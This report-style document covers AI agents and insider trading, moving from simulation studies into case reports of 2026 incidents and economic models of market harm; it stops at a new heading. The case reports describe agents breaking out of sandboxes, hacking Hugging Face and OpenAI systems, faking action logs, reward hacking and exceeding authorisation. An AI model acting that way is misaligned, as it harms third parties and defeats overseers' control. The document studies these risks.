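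A model can explain the law correctly and still break it, so a test of its legal judgment may not predict its conduct. Nandi and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by Avinash Kumar Pandey and Swati Rajwal that evaluates models' ethical judgments in market-abuse cases. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Bank of Italy tested conduct too, by having models play the head of a financial firm that could misuse its customers' money. Asked separately about the law, every model correctly explained fiduciary duty. GPT-4o even named misappropriation of customer funds as its first example of a breach, yet it misused the funds in every run of the basic scenario.

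### Limits of the simulations

The merger results are hard to apply to agents now on the market because the models tested are old. The newest of the seven came out in March 2025, about a year and a half before the study, and all of them were small or mid-sized even then. The results show that ordinary language models can trade on a tip and lie about it without being specially trained to, but not how often a leading model of late 2026 would do so.

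Results also depend on how the scenario is worded. The Bank of Italy researchers had at first failed to reproduce the trading part of the 2023 demonstration, and only later succeeded with their related test on customer funds. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* tests seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a scenario in which a colleague passes on news of an acquisition. Violation rates shifted substantially with small changes in the text, each tested in 300 trials. A violation rate from one version of a scenario is therefore weak evidence about any other version. Comparisons within a study, such as that between single agents and teams, are more trustworthy because the basic scenario stays the same.

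Another model usually does the grading. In the merger study it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and a person who checked 700 runs without seeing its grades agreed with it every time. This suggests that the model can reliably judge something as simple as whether the agent bought the shares. But the person checked only runs from before the honesty training, so the low rates afterwards depend on the model's grading alone. Manipulation is harder to judge. When Li and colleagues repeated their grading with models from two other developers, the share of misleading emails was 11.5% and 10.4% instead of 12.6%, and most of the disagreements over interpretation were about manipulation.

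A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Rivasseau reran the four models that had always refused and asked them whether the situation was real. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every time that it was an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times out of ten. The other two mostly refused to engage. Rivasseau points out that the question itself may have made the models suspect a test, so it remains unclear what they assumed in the original runs. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes refusals less reassuring. Violations are less alarming if the model treated the scenario as fiction and broke the rules as part of a role.

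The merger tip is also unusually easy to recognize as inside information, and the transcripts show that agents often did recognize it. Tests built around such an obvious tip would miss an agent that trades on unlabelled inside information without realizing what it is.

More important for the comparison with theft, someone gives the agent the tip. The simulation follows a fixed script in which the agent never has to decide whether to search a colleague's files or get past a password. Whether an agent trades on a tip therefore does not show whether it would go looking for one. Incidents in which agents entered real systems without permission are better evidence on that point.

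## Case reports: AI agents that took data without permission

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Nobody had given the agents inside information or asked them to look for it at Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

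The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a specified flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another.

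Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that exploiting the specified flaw would not work on 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

The agents could discuss them because of a gap in the sandboxes. Every agent could install software from a shared internal store, and on July 8 an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave notes there and posted a request for help. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI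 models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The same store gave the agents a way onto the internet. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. On July 11 the agents got into the company's production servers. Less than 13 hours after first running their own commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

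OpenAI later established that the agents ran commands on 41 servers. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets among the material accessed. All five were apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. The company found no other customer content affected.

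One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have read them. These agents gained nothing by keeping the data secret, whereas a human insider who trades on a secret has a reason to keep it from everyone else.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced its credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its disclosure does not include the cost of this work. METR's investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

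### What the agents were after

OpenAI first explained the agents' actions as an attempt to get the test answers. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face reached much the same conclusion in its timeline.

METR concluded instead that the agents hoped to find code or records at Hugging Face showing how the scoring worked, because they needed a way to make a cheat look legitimate. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out from published material how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag.

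METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 of them as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate.

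Still, METR's account is better supported than Hugging Face's, because METR's researchers could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recovered commands. In August, OpenAI moved closer to METR's account. It still described looking up solutions as a main cause, but added that beliefs about the scoring led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag.

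That belief was false. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted it on the first day and passed. The information they broke in for was worth nothing by the decision theorists' measure, since it could not have improved their scores, but they acted on what they expected it to be worth. So a company cannot assume that its data is safe just because it would be useless to an intruder.

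The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. METR found many such remarks in the samples it searched, and it found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

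A few agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". One hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles the merger simulation, in which teams traded more often than single agents. However, the Hugging Face case had no comparison group of isolated agents, so it is unclear how much the presence of other agents mattered.

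At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% faked some entries, all in what looked like small tests. Where METR found a stated reason, it was to fool the scoring program rather than people, but a faked record would also mislead a human investigator.

### How the companies and the public found out

The public learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted alarms had caught the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands,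 so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, suspicious activity inside OpenAI set off an alarm, and by July 20 its staff had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to learn that its own agents were responsible, and it announced its involvement on July 21.

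There had been earlier signs. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI repaired it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

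Hugging Face's timeline begins on July 9, two days before OpenAI says Hugging Face's servers were compromised. The timeline probably starts earlier because it includes what the agents did on another organisation's machine, which they took over on July 9 and used as a base.

METR's investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under study and could remove non-public information from the report. The three researchers had six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol's analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously by submitting a code change under a misleading label.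 METR's report may therefore describe the agents too charitably.

### Agents that took from their own principal

The July 19 alarm concerned OpenAI's own research computers, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of machines. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on these computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI was both the agents' principal and the holder of the data, so the case resembles an employee breaking into the boss's office to read a performance review before it is final.

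Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down the first model alone would not have kept them out.

OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products, but it had to rebuild the compromised systems and paused part of the training of models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

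In two episodes in May, agents working on tasks unrelated to hacking tried to get information they needed by means nobody had authorised. On May 8, an agent filling in a spreadsheet needed some linked files but had no internet access. It tried to break out through the software store to get them, and failed. On May 13, another agent searched Hugging Face for a missing scientific file, using an access token that belonged to somebody else. These episodes count against the objection that the agents in OpenAI's hacking test broke in because they were being tested on hacking.

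OpenAI also found that an agent had received a high reward for such conduct during training. The agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it obtained the original through a flaw in the testing system and copied it into its answer. It had briefly considered whether this was a problem and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI says that training reinforced this kind of cheating. An investment firm makes the same mistake if it scores its agent only on the account balance.

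### Medicare, paid data and a false police tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

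Late notice causes its own harm, because a data holder that does not know about a breach cannot change its passwords or warn anyone. Market-sensitive information may stay secret for only hours, so a warning that came months late would be almost useless.

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which the model had compromised real systems. The earliest was in April. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

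In each case, Claude's task was to retrieve hidden information from another machine on a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search of 481 million transcripts that identified four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

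These incidents are weaker evidence of an agent's willingness to break rules than the Hugging Face attack, because Claude had been told that its targets were simulated, whereas OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company. The website's owner would have suffered the same harm whether or not the agent knew the target was real.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, the best known of which is a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a police form on July 18. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, buying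 things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police still objected to the two-month delay in telling them, and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

According to a less publicised part of the disclosure, Claude models had also exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners offered only for a fee. This is closer to insider trading than the rest of the disclosure, and the owners lost at least the price of access. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

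### Lawsuits and inquiries

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said of OpenAI that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also got out of the lab and led to its author's criminal conviction.

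California filed a civil suit against OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's August account could help both sides. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It also stressed that the agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and that the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood what the message board meant.

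By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed on December 4. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that some lawyers see a possible defence in the EU's AI Act, which they argue exempts research and therefore doesn't cover tests on unreleased models.

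OpenAI has promised stricter isolation, more monitoring of its models' reasoning, and training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is broken. This training addresses the cause most directly, since so many of the agents on the message board had tasks they could not complete. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it works. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its origins in training, which METR says could take weeks or months. METR's own study of the July attack did not cover those origins.

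### From break-ins to trading

None of these incidents involved a trade, and no confirmed case of an AI agent trading on inside information appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such trading has not happened. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 recorded actions and set off alarms at a company with its own security team. By contrast, an agent that reads one email and buys some shares would leave a normal-looking login and an ordinary-looking order. Robinhood, for example, does not monitor the agents its customers connect.

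The incidents show that agents will sometimes search real systems for information they have no right to, while recognising that they lack permission. The simulations had left this open. If the files at Hugging Face had been unpublished earnings, the conduct would have looked much like Dorozhko's up to the point where he bought his options.

These cases cannot show how often agents take data without permission. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure covers only one company's hacking tests. The cases are also not independent. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the attack, but nearly all of those already on the message board did. A rate per agent means little when one agent's discovery can lead hundreds of others to join within hours.

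It is also uncertain whether a trading goal would have the same effect. The model that led the attack was a research prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it ran without the protections that customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software around the model, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A trading agent also has lawful ways to make some money, whereas many of the agents in July had no legitimate way to succeed. The nearest equivalent in finance is a profit target that no lawful strategy can reach, which a firm could easily set without realising it.

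## Economic models: what secret information costs other parties

The agent in the mailbox case buys shares at $40 that will soon be worth $52, so whoever sells to it misses out on $12 a share. Economic models of insider trading mostly concern another cost, which falls on people who never deal with the agent. Professional dealers know that some of their customers are better informed than they are, and they charge every customer for that risk.

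### How a dealer prices the risk

A dealer sells shares at an "ask" price and buys them at a lower "bid" price. The gap between the two is the bid–ask spread. Part of it pays for staff and computers, but Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that a spread would exist even if the dealer had no costs and made no profit. The cause is adverse selection, the loss a trader risks because the other side may know more.

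Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability, and the company will announce which tomorrow. If nobody knew the value in advance, a dealer could buy and sell at $100. But a fraction m of the dealer's customers do know. They buy if the share is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90. The other customers trade for unrelated reasons, such as paying a tuition bill or investing a bonus, and are equally likely to buy or sell. Each customer trades one share. The dealer knows m but cannot tell which customers know the value.

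If m is 20%, then 20 of every 100 customers are insiders. When the share is worth $110, all 20 insiders want to buy, and so do 40 of the other 80, for a total of 60 buyers. When it is worth $90, the insiders sell and only 40 customers want to buy. A request to buy therefore means there is a 60% chance that the share is worth $110, so its average value is 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. The dealer has to charge $102 to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay only $98 to a customer who wants to sell.

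For any m, the chance that the share is worth $110, given that a customer wants to buy it, is (1 + m)/2. This gives

ask = 110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

bid = 90 × (1 + m)/2 + 110 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 − 10m

spread = 20m

The spread is $1 when 5% of customers are informed and $4 when 20% are. The 20 in the formula is the distance between the two possible values. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) uses the general version, in which the spread is the informed fraction times that distance. Doubling the secret's effect on the value therefore widens the spread as much as doubling the informed fraction. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) also finds that the spread grows in proportion to the informed fraction, but derives this from conditions that a dealer's prices should meet.

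When m is 20%, each insider makes $8, and each outsider loses $2 compared with trading at $100. Among every hundred customers, the twenty insiders make $160 in total, the eighty outsiders lose $160, and the dealer breaks even. The outsiders probably never notice, because someone who sells a share for $98 cannot know that the price would have been $100 without insiders.

### When outsiders leave

The calculation assumes that outsiders trade no matter how much it costs them, but some will stop if trading becomes too expensive. Suppose half the outsiders will accept a loss of up to $1.50 on a trade and the other half up to $3. If 10 of the 100 customers are insiders, trading costs an outsider $1, so all the outsiders keep trading.

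If the number of insiders doubles to 20, the cost is $2, and the 40 outsiders with the lower limit leave. A third of the remaining 60 customers are then insiders, so the dealer has to raise the cost to $3.33, and the other 40 outsiders leave. With only insiders left, the dealer cannot break even at any price an insider would accept, so the market closes.

Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a market stays closed because dealers learn from trades. Each purchase makes the higher value seem a little more likely, and when trading stops, dealers learn nothing. The market reopens only when the insiders leave or the secret comes out some other way. It never closes if outsiders must trade at any price, so the damage depends on how easily they can do without the market.

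### How an insider hides

In the dealer example every customer trades one share, so it doesn't show how much an insider should buy. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, answered that question with a model that has one insider, competing dealers, and "noise traders", whose orders are random and unrelated to the share's value. The insider and the noise traders send in their orders together. The dealers see only the total and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total. A high total may mean that the insider has good news, or only that many noise traders happened to buy.

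Every extra share the insider buys raises the price of all the shares it is buying, so it limits its order. Its best order moves the price, on average, halfway to the true value. Suppose the price is $100, the insider knows the share is worth $110, and surprises of $10 are typical (one standard deviation). If the noise traders' orders typically add up to a net 1,000 shares bought or sold, the insider buys 1,000 shares. The price rises to $105 on average, and the insider makes $5,000. With twice as much noise trading, it could buy 2,000 shares at the same average price and make $10,000. The insider's profit comes from the noise traders, since the dealers break even.

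Kyle measures the effect on everyone else by the market's depth, the size of the order needed to move the price by a dollar. Depth is 200 shares in this example, and would be 100 if surprises of $20 were typical. A pension fund placing a large order without secret information would then pay more for its shares, because the dealers cannot rule out that it has some.

If trading goes on for many rounds, the insider spreads its purchases out, and the price reflects more of the secret at a steady rate until the end. An agent that had a week to use the merger plan would do better to buy a little at a time than to buy 10,000 shares within seconds.

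### The case for letting insiders trade

In *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information* (1985), the law professor Henry Manne restated the attack on the insider trading ban that he first made in 1966. He argues that insider trading doesn't injure any shareholder. Someone who sells shares on Tuesday to pay for a new roof would have sold them that day anyway. The seller would like to have had the insider's information, but a ban on insider trading doesn't provide it.

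Manne also argues that insiders make share prices more accurate, because they buy underpriced shares and sell overpriced ones. Accurate prices help direct capital to the companies that can use it best, and they make it easier to see which managers should be replaced. If insiders at a company with a failed product sell early, for example, the company will find it harder to raise money that would do more good elsewhere.

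Trading profits can also serve as pay. Manne argues that large companies are bad at rewarding employees who create something new, and that letting them trade on news of their own success is one way to reward them. Before the SEC took up the subject, companies were free to ban insider trading by their staff, and very few did. He takes this as a sign that shareholders did not want a ban, and objects that the law does not let a company opt out.

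Manne adds that no ban can work completely, because people can profit from a secret by not trading. If the investment firm in the mailbox case had planned to sell shares in the takeover target that morning, its agent could read the merger plan and cancel the sale. The firm would be $12 a share better off without placing an order. He thinks this may be the main way people use inside information.

The argument about the injured seller is right about when the homeowner sells but leaves out the price. In the dealer example, the homeowner gets $98 instead of $100, and the $2 difference goes to insiders.

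The argument about pay supports rewarding people who create value, with the consent of the company they work for. It does not apply to AI agents that take information without permission. The agent in the mailbox case has created nothing, and neither the bidder nor the target has agreed to pay the investment firm. A defense of such an agent on Manne's grounds would have to rely on the improvement in prices.

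### Do insiders improve prices and investment?

Marginal Revolution's *Should we legalize insider trading?* (2006) argues that legalization would bring some news into prices sooner but probably wouldn't do much for investment. Companies pay for most additional investment out of past profits and borrowing, so their share price has little influence on it. Share markets also exist to spread risk and help people save for retirement, and savers may stay away from a market they believe is unfair.

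Ausubel (1990), in *Insider Trading in a Rational Expectations Economy*, models an investment stage followed by a trading stage. Outsiders invest less if they expect insiders to exploit them in the trading stage. Insiders also lose from the reduced investment, and their loss can exceed their trading profits. When it does, a ban on insider trading makes everyone better off, including the insiders. The ban holds insiders to a promise not to trade on what they know, which they would gain from making in advance but would be tempted to break once they held a secret.

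*Insider Trading: Should It Be Prohibited?* (Leland, 1992) is more favourable to Manne. When insider trading is allowed in the model, share prices are higher on average and reflect more information, and companies invest as much or more. Insiders and the companies' original owners gain. Outside investors lose, and so do people who have to trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Total welfare can rise or fall, depending on how strongly investment responds to the share price.

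In one set of calculations, Leland chose values to resemble the US stock market and held investment fixed. Letting insiders trade cut outside investors' welfare by more than half and more than doubled the cost to people who had to trade. Yet total welfare fell by less than 0.1%, because others gained almost as much as these groups lost. When investment responds to prices, insider trading raises total welfare once a 10% rise in the share price leads companies to invest only about 0.5% more.

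Leland gives news of a possible takeover as an example of information that can change a share price without changing what the company invests. By that reasoning, the merger plan in the mailbox is among the secrets whose use does the most harm for the least benefit. But this result depends on who the outside investors are. If they are also the company's original owners, insider trading slightly raises total welfare in the same calculations, even with fixed investment.

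Leland assumes that the number of insiders doesn't affect how much outsiders know. In *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*, Fishman and Hagerty (1992) drop this assumption and find that insiders can make prices less accurate. Their model adds analysts who pay for research and recover the cost by trading. A better-informed insider cuts into the analysts' profits, so some stop doing research.

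The insider does not fully replace the analysts who leave because, as in Kyle's model, it limits its trading to protect its profit. Suppose each analyst's research is as precise as what the public already knows, and the insider's information is three times as precise. In Fishman and Hagerty's formula, the insider then adds only 1.8 times as much to the accuracy of the price as one analyst does, so the price becomes less accurate if more than 1.8 analysts leave (the model allows fractions of an analyst). This happens in a market that starts with four analysts.

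This result depends on analysts being quick to quit. If their costs differ so that only a few are close to giving up, the insider can make the price more accurate. Insider trading also makes the price more accurate when a company had only one analyst to lose. Fishman and Hagerty therefore expect it to harm price accuracy more at large companies, which many analysts follow. An agent with access to confidential files would probably have the same effect as their insider, because it would make lawful research on the companies concerned less worth paying for.

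### If many agents learn secrets at once

Most of these models have one insider or a few. With AI agents there could be thousands, since a single leaked file might reach that many within minutes.

In the dealer example, raising the informed share of customers from 5% to 20% quadruples the opening spread. But the dealer also learns faster, because more of the orders carry information. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that when insiders are a small minority, doubling their number roughly doubles the spread and quarters the time the price takes to reflect the secret. The total cost to outsiders therefore depends on how long the secret lasts.

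| | 5% informed | 20% informed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening spread | $1 | $4 |
| Average number of trades until the dealer is 95% sure of the true value | 600 | 40 |
| Outsiders' total loss if the news comes out after 10 trades | about $5 | about $14 |
| Outsiders' total loss if the news comes out only after the price has absorbed it | about $260 | about $56 |

If an earnings report is due in an hour, a leak to many agents is worse for outsiders than a leak to one. A leak to one is worse if the secret will last for months, because a lone agent can take money from outsiders for longer.

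These figures assume that the dealer knows how many customers are informed, which *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) calls "not necessarily very realistic". If a sudden leak meant that a dealer faced 20% insiders after setting its prices for 5%, it would lose an average of $1.50 per trade. After a few such losses, dealers would probably widen the spread on any share where they thought a leak was possible, including many where none had occurred. The same survey of market research reports that real spreads narrow much more slowly than the model predicts, so the quick recovery in the right-hand column may be too optimistic.

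The speed also depends on whether the agents compete. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) describes Holden and Subrahmanyam's extension of Kyle's model, in which several insiders know the same secret.

 

In the 2011 paper, each informed trader hurries to trade before the others move the price, and the market becomes extremely deep almost immediately. Outsiders then face little risk of losing money to better-informed traders. Fishman and Hagerty likewise find that a given amount of information makes prices more accurate when more traders share it evenly.

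AI traders might not compete so hard. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who let learning algorithms trade in a version of Kyle's market. The algorithms ended up trading cautiously and sharing high profits, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Random price movements had caused losses on some of their early aggressive trades, and the algorithms did not try such trades often enough to learn that they were profitable. If agents traded this way on a shared secret, the price would take longer to reflect it. Whether agents built on language models would do so is uncertain, and Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what such agents are optimising.

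Agents might also learn different secrets. In *The Economics of Insider Trading*, David Friedman imagines a market in which every investor has inside information about one or two companies and puts the rest of their money elsewhere to spread the risk. Suppose every investor is informed in 5% of their trades. With a spread of $1, they make $9.50 on each of those trades and lose $0.50 on each of the others, so their average profit is zero.

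But finding secrets costs money. If each investor's agent spends $0.30 per trade on the search, every investor is $0.30 per trade worse off than in a market without secrets. An investor who stopped searching while the others continued would lose $0.50 per trade. All of them would benefit from a rule that stopped the search, much as Ausubel's insiders benefit from a ban. Investors without such an agent already lose $0.50 per trade.

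### A leaked bid

A leak also changes what people pay in a sealed-bid auction, which has no dealer or spread. Suppose two firms bid for a licence. Each knows what the licence is worth to itself, and that value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. If one firm bids half its value, the other's best strategy is to do the same. A firm with value v that bids b then wins with probability 2b/100, so its expected profit is (v − b) × 2b/100, which is highest when b is half of v.

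Now suppose that one firm's agent gets to see the rival's bid. If the licence is worth more to the firm than that bid, it bids a cent more and wins. Otherwise it lets the rival have the licence. These are the average results:

| | No leak | One firm sees the other's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | $33.3 | $25.0 |
| Rival's profit | $16.7 | $8.3 |
| Informed firm's profit | $16.7 | $29.2 |
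| Total surplus | $66.7 | $62.5 |

The informed firm gains $12.50, while the seller and the rival lose $8.33 each. Their combined losses exceed the informed firm's gain by $4.17 because the licence sometimes goes to the firm that values it less. If the licence is worth $100 to the rival and $60 to the informed firm, the rival bids $50 and the informed firm outbids it, so the licence produces $60 instead of $100. The licence goes to the lower-value firm in a quarter of the auctions.

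The rival can't protect itself by bidding differently, even if it knows about the leak. Its bid of b now wins only if the licence is worth less than b to the informed firm, which has a probability of b/100 instead of 2b/100. That halves the expected profit from every bid it might sensibly make, but half its value remains the best bid. (If values followed another pattern, the best bid could change.)

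The rival can decide not to bid. If preparing a bid costs $10, bidding is worthwhile at an expected profit of $16.70 but not at $8.30. The informed firm would then be the only bidder, and without a minimum price it could win the licence for almost nothing. The seller's revenue would fall from $33.30 to about zero, a much bigger loss than the table shows. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) makes a similar point, citing earlier research which found that honest bidders change how they bid or whether they take part when they expect corruption. The paper adds that the loss depends on what leaks. Knowing the highest bid lets a favoured bidder adjust its own, while knowing who the bidders are makes side deals possible.

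Human officials already leak bids. *Corruption in Auctions* (2021) describes a scheme in which the auctioneer lets the highest bidder lower its bid to the second-highest in return for a bribe. If the scheme doesn't change the original bids, the seller loses money but the goods still go to the same buyer.

*Stealed-bid Auctions* (2019) estimates that bid leaks corrupted about 9% of the auctions in its data on Russian public procurement, where the lowest bid wins. *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) cites an estimate of 16% when auctions with only two participants are included. A firm that has seen the other bids tends to bid last and win, so the researchers infer leaks from that pattern. However, cartels can also produce it, and the method misses leaks that did not help the favoured firm win.

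### Trade secrets, statistics and test answers

The auction example suggests assessing other leaks by what people do differently once they expect them. Suppose a company could develop a new manufacturing process for $10 million and earn $15 million from it as long as the process stayed secret. If the company expects a competitor's agent to copy the process and cut those earnings to $7 million, it won't develop it. Once the process exists, however, copying lowers prices for customers. A leaked trade secret can therefore do good in the short run, unlike a leaked bid, but it does harm later because companies that expect leaks develop fewer inventions.

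Official statistics are different because a government will keep producing them even if they leak. An agent that got the monthly employment figures a minute early could use them to trade shares, bonds and currencies, and its profit would come almost entirely from other traders. Manne's argument about prices is weakest here, since no company would invest differently if a price were correct one minute sooner. Dealers who feared such leaks would widen their spreads before each release, and analysts who forecast the figures lawfully would earn less from their work.

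Leaked test answers harm people who rely on the results. Suppose half of all candidates for a job are competent, and a test passes 90% of the competent ones and 10% of the others. An employer can then be 90% sure that someone who passed is competent. If a fifth of the incompetent candidates get the answers in advance and pass, the employer can be only 76% sure. Honest candidates who passed lose part of the value of their result, much as honest investors pay a wider spread. Buyers who choose AI models by their test scores would face the same problem if agents like those in OpenAI's hacking test obtained answers or scoring records and used them undetected.

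### Where the comparison with insider trading fails

All of these losses come from somebody's decision to trade, bid, invest or hire. A leak can also be costly without any such decision. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and those costs would have been the same if the stolen data had been worthless to everyone.

One of the agents in that attack also copied private data into a public dataset. In the dealer example, publishing the secret reduces the spread to zero because the dealer then knows as much as the insiders. But publication can be the worst outcome for the secret's owner. If someone published the merger plan, the target's shares would rise from $40 towards $52 before the bidder could make its offer, and the bidder might have to pay more or give up.

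Privacy can be harmed without any effect on prices. An agent that reads a patient's psychiatric record and does nothing with it has gained nothing by the decision theorists' measure, but the patient may still reasonably feel wronged. When prices do change, the harm can appear as a benefit in the models. If an insurer's agent obtained medical records and the insurer raised premiums for the sick, premiums would reflect each customer's risk more accurately. Patients would see this as the harm, but it would be a benefit under Manne's argument. Patients who expected it might tell their doctors less, much as Ausubel's outsiders invest less.

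Some secrets also protect wrongdoing. In *Dirks*, the employees who talked to the analyst were exposing a fraud at their company, and their silence would have helped it continue. Or suppose two suppliers secretly agree to charge a city $12 million for work that would cost $10 million under honest competition. An agent that found and reported the agreement would save the city $2 million, even if it had no right to open the file. Its principal might prefer to sell the suppliers' shares short first, betting that their price will fall. The potential profit would give the principal a reason to report the agreement, but also a reason to wait until it had placed the bet.

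## Market data and surveys: insider trading, prices and trust

In the economic models, trading on a secret widens bid-ask spreads and moves prices before the news comes out, and outsiders who expect such trading invest less. These predictions are hard to test because insiders hide their trades, and the ones who get caught may be unusual. A series of thefts from newswires, the companies that distribute corporate announcements, lets researchers avoid part of this problem, because they know which unpublished announcements the thieves could read, even when they don't know who traded.

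### Stolen earnings reports

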